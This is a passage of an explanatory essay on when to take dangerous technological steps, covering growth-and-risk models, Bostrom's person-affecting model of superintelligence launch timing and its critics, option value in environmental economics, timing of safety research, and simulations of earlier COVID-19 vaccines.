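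A sensible planner would respond to faster, riskier progress with more caution, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this can offset the convexity. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total danger if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in their simulation. The result assumes that safety measures protect against every experiment under way at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. They describe the model as far from a thorough study of transition risk.

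### From faster growth to a safest rate of growth

The claim about growth has changed between versions of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. The abstract of the 2020 version says that faster growth during the time of perils raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In that model, society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but may reduce the number of dangerous years by making society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. The 2019 draft also allowed for a case in which consumption adds danger so much more strongly than safety spending removes it that catastrophe can't be averted.

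By 2024 Trammell and Aschenbrenner had replaced the two kinds of research with a single level of technology that rises on a given path, so their main argument shifted to the time spent at each level. They also added the analysis of transition risk. In the abstract of their working paper from that year, they write that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs.

In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate consumption and safety do not conflict. According to a passage that 2PM reproduces, convex transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

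Suppose that ζ = 2 and that, at today's speed, a given amount of technological progress carries a 1% state risk and a 4% transition risk, about 5% in total. At half speed, the state risk doubles to 2% and the transition risk falls to 2%, for a total of 4%, the lowest possible. At a quarter of today's speed, the total is about 5% again, and it keeps rising at slower speeds. If the state risk is instead 4% and the transition risk 1%, the safest speed is twice today's.

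Both cases fit the claim that the safest growth rate is positive, but they have opposite implications for whether to slow down. Choosing between them requires knowing how much of the danger comes from existing technologies and how much from the pace of new experiments, and nobody has good measurements of either.

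## Timing models for a single dangerous step

The growth models describe how risk changes along a whole path of technological progress. Timing models address a narrower choice, like the heart patient's in the first section. They calculate how long to delay a single dangerous step when precautions improve during the wait and the step would remove other dangers if it went well.

The two main models in this section both concern superintelligence, and their mathematics is nearly the same. Their answers can differ by decades because they include different losses from waiting.

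### The basic rule

Bostrom credits a minimalist model of the problem to Binder (2021). Let p be the transition risk if someone took the step now, and let h be the yearly hazard rate from everything else. A good outcome requires humanity to survive the wait and then the step, so its probability is the product of those two chances.

One more year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving the wait by the fraction h, but raises the chance that the step succeeds, 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than h. If precautions reduce p by a fraction k each year, the chance of success rises by kp, which is kp/(1 − p) as a proportion of its present level. Setting this equal to h gives the transition risk at which to stop waiting:

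p = h/(k + h).

Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and falls by 10% of its value each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful transition from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%, which far exceeds the background hazard. The yearly improvement shrinks as the transition risk falls, and it equals the background hazard when the transition risk reaches about 1%, after roughly 30 years. Waiting until then gives an overall chance of a good outcome of about 96%, compared with 80% for acting today.

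The date doesn't need to be exact. In this example, acting ten years too early lowers the overall chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and acting ten years too late lowers it by about 0.4.

If precautions never improve, waiting only adds background danger, so the best time to act is now, however dangerous the step is. This assumes that the background danger continues until the step succeeds. If the danger would end without the step, as it did in the earlier thirty-year example, humanity might do better never to take it.

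### Why frightened actors move too early

Under this rule, the best time to act depends on the dangers an actor faces. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war might put the risk to its own survival at 1% a year. If precautions improve at the same 10%, that government, judging by its own survival alone, should act when the transition risk falls to about 9%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes about 8 years instead of 30. If a failed step would kill everyone, acting this early lowers humanity's chance of a good outcome from about 96% to about 90%.

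The government calculates correctly, but it counts its own destruction as a loss comparable to human extinction, while the rest of humanity suffers most of the harm from a failed step. If several governments or companies could take the step, the most frightened one is likely to set the date for everyone.

A treaty that halved the government's danger to 0.5% a year would lower its threshold to about 5% and postpone the step by about another six years. Faster safety work also limits the damage from the government's fear. If precautions reduced the risk by 50% a year, the frightened government would act at about 2%, and a planner concerned only with human extinction would act at about 0.2%.

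### A 97% risk of death

Bostrom's 2026 working paper in effect treats every living person as a frightened actor. He takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Their background hazard is ordinary mortality, which is far higher than the background hazard to humanity as a whole.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which would raise life expectancy to around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%.

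The threshold depends on how much people would gain from a successful launch. If it would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold is 33%, or 67% if life would also be twice as good. The calculation also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. One commenter on Bostrom's forum version of the paper asked what would happen if only billionaires did. If a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the threshold would be 77%. If only a few thousand people got the treatment, it would be almost zero.

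Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that almost everyone would find the second option abhorrent, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the first, since the survivors could have descendants.

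Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The simple model is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy under its assumptions, and it ignores how the benefits are distributed. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to continue, even if the expected outcomes were the same. The lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

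The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. In the model described next, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year leads to a launch when it is still about 32%. The commenter seems right, because the models average over individual prospects and each person's prospects are the same in both deals, so a reason to treat the deals differently has to come from outside the calculation.

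### How long to wait

Bostrom then allows the launch date to vary. The hazard rate for living people is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, until the launch, and 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Safety work reduces the transition risk at a steady proportional rate, r. Expected life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(1/40 − 1/1,400)/(1/40 + r).

This is almost Binder's rule with a background hazard of 2.5% instead of 0.1%. The small difference arises because people also get to live during the wait, and a successful launch doesn't make them immortal. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%, compared with 1% in the calculation about human extinction. The table gives the paper's best waiting times for a range of starting risks.

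| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
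| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the paper's table gives 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4. A commenter found the error by recalculating the table.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour short waits. If the risk falls by 90% a year, two years reduce even a 95% risk to below 1%, and waiting longer gains little. If it falls by 1% a year from 50%, a year's wait raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%, a relative improvement of 1%, while 2.5% of the people who could have benefited die. Launching at once is therefore better in the model. If the risk starts at 80%, the same rate of progress raises the chance of success from 20% to 20.8%, a relative improvement of 4%, so waiting is worthwhile.

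The longest waits therefore occur when progress is slow but still fast enough to outpace deaths. If the starting risk is 80%, the longest wait is about 20 years, when the risk falls by about 2.5% a year.

A third commenter suspected that the rule would never permit a launch, because a year into a three-year wait the people then alive would still have 40 years left on average, and the same calculation should give three years again. This would be correct if nothing else had changed, but in Bostrom's model the transition risk has fallen in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years, so the planned date stays the same.

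The worry applies if the promised safety progress does not arrive, since each new calculation would then start from the same risk as the last. Bostrom describes two other ways in which waiting could become permanent. People often give much more weight to immediate costs than to distant ones, so a launch that looks sensible ten years ahead may look frightening on the day. It might also be that the people in charge are always neither old nor sick, so each generation would prefer to wait a few decades and would then be replaced by others with the same preference. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

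### Discounting and aversion to risk

Discounting the future at 3% a year makes a 1,400-year life worth about 33 present years and an ordinary remaining life worth about 18. This lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97% to about 44%.

Discounting also lengthens the best wait, especially when safety progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows only from 9.4 years to 11.3, and at 50% a year it doesn't change.

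Discounting the future can raise the risk at which to launch if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life. If the risk falls by 10% a year and quality of life would not change, a 3% discount rate lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to 15%. If life afterwards would be immeasurably better, the same discount rate raises it from 19% to 34%.

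Even an infinitely good prize does not justify launching regardless of the risk. With such a prize, each year of waiting reduces its value by 5.5%, 2.5% through deaths and 3% through impatience. When the risk is above 34%, a year of safety work improves the chance of success by more than 5.5%. The formula is Binder's rule with a background hazard of 5.5%.

Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He uses a utility function in which each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, with the curvature taken from studies in health economics. Someone with this utility function would need about a 60% chance of success to accept the gamble.

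With that attitude to risk, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Without the risk aversion, it would be 6.7 years. After 8.4 years, the launch still carries a risk of about 21%. People who would demand much better odds than 60% for the doubling bet should want to wait longer.

### An economist's version

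Charles Jones, whose comparison of invention to Russian roulette appeared in the previous section, studied a related choice in 2024. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones's planner decides how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it is used.

Suppose each year of using the AI raises all future consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is then worth the risk if 1% of the value of a year of life is less than 10% of a year's consumption, that is, if people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in it. The value of a year of life rises relative to consumption as people get richer, because of the wealth effect described earlier, so at some point the planner should stop using the AI.

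Bostrom reports that the best length of use is very sensitive to how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer, a parameter that also governs safety spending in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Jones's planner tolerates a much higher total risk if the AI also reduces ordinary death rates. The gain is then in years of life, which extinction would also take away, so it doesn't shrink relative to that loss as people grow richer. Longer life also accounts for most of the willingness to take large risks in Bostrom's paper.

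### A pause once the system exists

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers cannot test a system that nobody has built. Bostrom expects moderate progress until superintelligence becomes technically possible, and then a burst of progress, since researchers could study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Progress would then slow, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

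In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then by 25% a year for one year, by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The first 16 months remove nearly half of the risk. At the 5% rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. The table shows the best pause length, counted from the day the system exists, if progress before that day is also 5% a year. These calculations include the 3% discount rate, the aversion to risk and the doubled quality of life.

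| System arrives in | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

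The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. The best pause tends to end when a productive stage does, so its length largely reflects his assumption about how long the burst of fast progress lasts. Nobody has measured the length of that burst, since the system does not exist. If the burst lasted five years, the best pauses would be much longer in many of the scenarios.

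The figures are less robust than the idea that a month of delay is worth more once the real system exists. That idea would hold for any technology whose faults are hard to find before it is built. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be prepared to slow down before full deployment.

The first half of that advice, to build the system early, needs stronger assumptions. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose when the system arrives, building early is often the best plan. If the system would otherwise arrive in ten years and the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. This calculation assumes that the burst of safety progress is equally productive whether researchers have prepared for ten years or not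 at all. If they need the earlier work to make good use of the system, building it immediately would make the burst less productive.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. AI that falls just short of superintelligence might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. Doubling the death rate shortens some of the best pauses, though usually not by much. If medicine cut deaths to one in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, longer pauses would be worthwhile. If the system were five years away and the risk today were 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3.

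Several commenters argued that Bostrom had neglected this alternative, and pointed to longevity research and cryonics (preserving bodies or brains in the hope of later revival). He agreed that progress in either would justify a later launch. He thought the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people could be made safe both individually and collectively.

### Safety tests during the pause

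In another version of the model, the decision-maker does not know the risk. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Safety work reduces the risk as before, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% fails a test 30% of the time.

Passing one of these tests does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but it helps rule out the worst cases. Before any test, the average of the seven possible risks is 50%. If researchers tested the system straight away, a pass would lower that estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

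Because the test results are unknown in advance, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep waiting if they go badly, instead of fixing a launch date. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait in some of Bostrom's eight scenarios and shortens it in others. In one, the average wait after the system exists rises from 1.5 years to 3.0, and the risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

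Testing improves the expected result in every scenario, though by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He also points out that testing has value only if the people in charge would let the results change their decision.

### Why the best date depends on age

All these figures assume 40 remaining years of life, the average. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a long wait.

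His formula can be applied to individuals. If the transition risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left does best to wait about 12.7 years, until the risk is 13%. Someone with ten years left does best to wait about four months, until it is 48%, so two people could agree on every fact and still want launch dates more than twelve years apart.

Many ethical views give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this would usually favour an earlier launch, since the worse-off include many people who are sick or near death. The main exception is what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view favours a later launch, because the young risk losing many years that matter while the old would gain little from living longer.

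He rejects the view because the drawbacks of old age today, such as illness and loneliness, would not apply if medicine restored people's health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study supports the claim that old people value their lives, but it is harder to infer from it whether they would value another thousand years.

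People also care about each other. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, though he considers only relatives and friends who are already alive.

### Leaving out people not yet born

The strongest criticism on the forum concerned future generations. One commenter compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who does not want to die but is indifferent to killing others. The commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

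Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethical theory. He compared it to one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different ethical theories each have some influence, and said it was useful to work out what each group would want. He also said that governments in practice come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. His earlier papers took the opposite approach. In one from 2003, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

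The commenter agreed that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but thought this very different from not caring about extinction. Almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Bostrom's model gives future people no weight, but his point about governments only justifies giving them less weight than present people.

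Giving future generations even a small weight changes the results a great deal. Another commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, waiting 8 months maximizes their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of about 11 years, which lowers the risk to about 6%, compared with about 19% after 8 months. If people would give up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

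Under Binder's rule, someone who cares only about humanity's survival and faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year would wait about 30 years from the same starting point, until the risk was about 1%. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than half of the people alive today would die during that wait. The two models can share every assumption about AI and still give waits of 8 months and 30 years, so their disagreement is mostly about ethics.

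### Preferences and consent

Haggstrom makes the same complaint about future people in *Full speed ahead!*, a newsletter essay about Bostrom's paper and another by the head of the AI company Anthropic, and adds two more. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that a calculation overrides what people want if it treats them as willing to accept a 95% chance because taking the risk would lengthen their expected lives.

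He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he concedes might be too much, but he thinks it is reasonable to require a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

The analogy with surgery is weakest here because a patient decides whether to accept the danger of their own operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom responded to a similar complaint on the forum by saying that his analysis leaves open who should make the choice. A patient with the final say may still want to know the odds, and different groups can use the calculations to see where their interests lie. These are reasons to do the calculations, but they don't give anyone permission to act on the results.

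Haggstrom calls Bostrom's stated limits a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one perspective, while policymakers may take the conclusions literally. The paper states that its analysis implies no particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. But its abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

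## Waiting in order to learn

Most of the timing models above take the speed of safety progress as given, so a decision-maker can fix the date in advance. But people often wait because they don't know how dangerous a step is and hope to find out. If a choice is irreversible and relevant information is coming, keeping the choice open has its own value, which economists call option value.

Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper on investment. The standard example is a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows roughly what the crops will be worth, but nobody has screened most of the forest's species for useful properties, and a cleared forest does not come back. An ordinary cost-benefit study compares the average value of clearing the forest with the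 average value of keeping it. If the government could learn more before deciding, this comparison is biased towards clearing.

### A two-period example

Suppose a government can release mosquitoes engineered to spread through the wild population and stop malaria. Nobody could recall them. Release would bring 20 units of benefit over the next five years. After that, there is an 80% chance that the mosquitoes prove harmless and bring another 100 units, and a 20% chance that they damage other species and cause a loss of 300 units. Five years of laboratory research would show whether they are harmless.

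| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 120 | −280 | 40 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 100 | −300 | 20 |

Releasing now is worth 40 on average, which is better than nothing. Waiting is worth 80, because it avoids an expected loss of 60 (a fifth of 300) and gives up only 20 of early benefit. Waiting is better even for someone indifferent to risk, since the table compares plain averages.

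Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it, which is 60 in this case. The government should give up at most that much early benefit in order to wait. If release brought 70 units in the first five years, releasing now would be worth 90 and would be the better choice, although the option value would still be 60. Option value is never negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) corrected a critic who had confused the two.

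Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a firm can pay $900 for a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will permanently be $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% discount rate, the firm earns $200 on average if it builds now and about $341 if it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen.

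Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two theories are equivalent, but the OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a 2014 proof by Traeger that the concepts are distinct, though related. In the mosquito example, Dixit and Pindyck would measure the gain from being able to postpone as 80 minus 40, or 40, while Arrow and Fisher's measure gives 60. The two measures agree only if the government would have waited even if it expected to learn nothing. Fisher's explanation of where the value comes from applies to both. Postponing helps because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and the information helps because the decision is still open.

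Few real estimates of option value exist. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked out a partly hypothetical case about a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed that preserving its habitat had a 25% chance of paying off and that developing the land had a 90% chance. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation. Even so, the option value was $0.33 billion, so immediate development made sense only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found a positive option value for forests in Costa Rica, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth.

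The theory also gives less clear-cut results when a decision-maker can choose any amount of development instead of all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

### When waiting teaches nothing useful

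If no information arrives, releasing the mosquitoes now becomes the better choice. Waiting five years and then releasing them is worth 20, compared with 40 for releasing now, because the danger is the same and the early benefit is lost. Unlike the pure delay described earlier, which gains safe years, this wait loses value because it postpones the technology's benefits along with its dangers, and no catastrophe would otherwise occur.

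Waiting has an intermediate value if the research might miss the harm. If the laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful mosquito and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 50, which is more than releasing now. Releasing now is better if the chance of detection is below one in three.

Research is also worthless if its findings could not change the decision, and this can happen even to a careful government when the possible loss is very large. Suppose the harmful outcome causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 300. Releasing now is then a bad bet, so without research the government would never release. If the research has a 50% chance of detecting the harm, a clean result still leaves about an 11% chance of the harmful outcome, which is too high to justify release. The government would therefore refuse after either result. Only a test with more than a 60% chance of detecting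 the harm could change its decision. The larger the possible loss, the better a test must be at detecting harm to justify waiting for it.

Waiting is hardest to justify when people can learn about a technology only by using it. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning". Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Waiting then yields no knowledge, and the need to learn becomes a reason for some development. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (1997) shows, using the example of releasing genetically modified organisms, that the usual argument for caution can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

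Fisher and Hanemann thought that this case was less common than their critics supposed. For instance, biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat. They also pointed out that the case for waiting depends heavily on how much development it takes to learn. If the government could release the mosquitoes on an island with a tenth of the country's malaria, and the results there settled the question, the trial would be worth 76 units on average, almost as much as learning in the laboratory and nearly twice as much as releasing them everywhere at once. But if the mosquitoes could fly to the mainland, the trial would carry the same danger as the full release.

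David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a broader version of the problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society could easily change or stop it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. For example, a city may discover the harms of heavy car traffic only when it already has suburbs that nobody can reach without a car.

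Leaving a new technology unused for ten years does little about the dilemma, because the harms that only use would reveal stay hidden. A slow introduction can help if it gives people time to notice harm while they can still withdraw the technology. Waiting can also help if people can do part of the learning before the irreversible step, as in Bostrom's model of safety tests, where researchers study a finished system that nobody has launched. If a danger might end humanity the first time it appears, people must be able to contain even a small trial.

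### When waiting closes options

So far, waiting has kept every choice open, but when a pollutant builds up, waiting removes choices. Suppose a factory discharges a chemical into a lake, and a town can pay 30 units per decade to stop it. There is a 40% chance that the chemical is harmful, in which case one decade of discharge will do permanent damage worth 120 units. The town will learn in ten years whether it is harmful.

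The town could stop the discharge now and resume it after ten years if the chemical turns out to be safe. The expected cost of this plan is 30 for the first decade plus 40% of another 30 for the second, or 42, which is less than the expected damage of 48 if the discharge continues. A town that ignored the prospect of learning would instead compare 48 with 60, the cost of stopping the discharge for two decades, and let it continue. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to act now, because the town can resume the discharge later but cannot restore a ruined lake.

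*Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) found that the chance that a policy can't be scaled back later is a reason to start smaller, while the chance that it can't be scaled up is a reason to start bigger. If neither change will be possible, irreversibility can favor starting either smaller or bigger. Climate policy involves both problems, because money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover and warming from accumulated greenhouse gases is hard to reverse.

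People can easily overlook this distinction when they call for more research before a decision. A laboratory that waits for more evidence before publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus can still publish it next year. But if a government waits for more evidence before deciding whether to restrict such recipes, someone may publish one in the meantime, and a later restriction could not undo that.

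### Work that needs elapsed time

How much people learn during a delay depends on the kind of work involved. More people can speed up some of it, such as searching a million lines of software for errors. Other work needs elapsed time. To find out whether a vaccine causes harm two years after the injection, researchers have to wait two years, however many volunteers they recruit. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls this need for elapsed time "serial depth". His example is a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next.

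Suppose a defence requires eight years of trials, each of which depends on the one before, followed by 60 person-years of analysis. Ten analysts would have it ready in 14 years, twenty in 11 and sixty in nine, but no number of analysts could have it ready in less than eight. If the danger arrives in 12 years, either hiring ten more analysts or delaying the danger by two years would let the first ten's defence be ready in time. If it arrives in seven, no budget is large enough, and the defence can be ready only if the danger is delayed. A delay is therefore hardest to replace when the remaining work takes time that extra staff can't shorten.

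Ord is less sure of serial depth than of anything else in his essay. The business examples he knew of suggested delays of a couple of years at most, and starting a long sequence early risks working on the wrong problem. He calls the second difficulty nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and which precautions will matter. He thinks research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be decades later, when people know more and have better tools.

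Other work is worth more if it comes early. Training, fundraising and recruitment let people do more later, and Ord suggests that an hour of early movement-building might produce a hundred hours of later work. Changing direction is also more useful the sooner it happens. He advised favouring such general preparation at first and leaving most direct research until the danger was closer, except for early studies that show whether a danger is credible or attract other scientists to it. He wrote in 2014, when the median expert in a survey expected roughly human-level AI around 2040.

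On this account, the value of a delay depends on when it comes. A delay decades before the danger mostly adds time for recruitment and training, which helps only if people care enough about a distant danger to do that work. A delay shortly before the danger adds time for direct research when researchers can best understand the danger.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted much of this but added that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it comes early, only people working now can do anything about it, and fewer people will have worked on it than if it comes later. He also assumed that the difficulty of the problem is very uncertain, so a solution might take ten person-years or ten thousand. The chance of success then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling of the work adds about the same amount to that chance.

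Under this assumption, if researchers start from nothing and work at a steady pace, a five-year delay raises the chance of success about seven times as much when the danger is five years away as when it is fifty years away. The delay doubles the total work in the first case but adds only a tenth in the second. If the field is instead growing by a constant percentage each year, each year of delay raises the chance of success by about the same amount, whenever the danger is due.

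Cotton-Barratt used two models to compare safety work for AI arriving within twenty years with safety work for AI arriving in the fifty years after that. The inputs came from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose median estimate was that early arrival was about a fifth as likely as late arrival. In the first model, where extra work does not attract more work, effort on the early case was about three times as valuable. In the second, where it does, effort on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates varied so much that replacing one person's with another's could reverse the conclusion. Someone who now thinks the two periods equally likely, and keeps the other median estimates, would favour the early case by a factor of 15 in the first model and three in the second.

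*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a later discussion on the EA Forum, gives a reason to put more weight on the case where AI arrives late. If AI arrives later, its capabilities will probably improve more gradually after it arrives, which would make it easier for institutions to respond well. Preventing an AI takeover would then be worth more, because the future that followed would probably be better.

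## Simulations of earlier vaccines and of masked global warming

The mosquito and factory examples used invented numbers. Researchers can get more realistic ones by modeling an epidemic or the climate, changing one date and comparing the results. In models of COVID-19, earlier vaccines save millions of lives. The value of the time gained is much less certain in models of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, because the cooling hides the warming from carbon dioxide, which keeps building up.

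### Vaccines within 100 days

The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial took place on December 8, 2020, 332 days after the virus's genome became public. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pathogen. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024), which CEPI funded, estimated how many deaths that speed would have prevented. It extended a model used in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), which estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year.

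In the model, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and some die. The speed of the epidemic depends on how many others an infected person would infect if nobody were immune. This number falls when people stay at home and rises when they go out again. For each of 180 countries, Barnsley and colleagues adjusted the number over time until the simulated deaths matched the country's excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the expected number. They left out China, partly because its large population would have heavily influenced the total.

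They then kept each country's path unchanged, including its restrictions, but started vaccination on April 20, 2020, 232 days before it actually began. Each country vaccinated at the pace it later achieved. In this simulation, there were 8.33 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the excess deaths in that period.

Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.80 million of these, mainly because many had vaccinated few people when the delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries accounted for only 1.33 million, since their actual vaccination campaigns had already prevented about 8 million deaths.

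The team also varied supply, delivery and restrictions. In the better-supplied version, no country runs out of doses, and every country vaccinates at least 40% of its people in the first year. In one version with earlier reopening, governments lift all restrictions over two months once they have vaccinated 80% of people over 60 or, in high-income countries, 80% of all adults. In the other, every government starts reopening once it has vaccinated 80% of people over 60, beginning with schools and lifting the remaining restrictions over the following six months.

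| Deaths averted by the end of 2021 | Restrictions as in reality | Schools first, the rest over six months | Everything lifted over two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines 232 days earlier | 8.33 million | 7.12 million | 5.76 million |
| Also more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11.01 million | 10.30 million | 9.20 million |

Lifting restrictions over two months gives up almost a third of the 8.33 million but spares the average country 70 days of restrictions. Barnsley and colleagues consider the 11.01 million figure unlikely, because governments with that much vaccine would probably have reopened sooner.

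### What a month is worth

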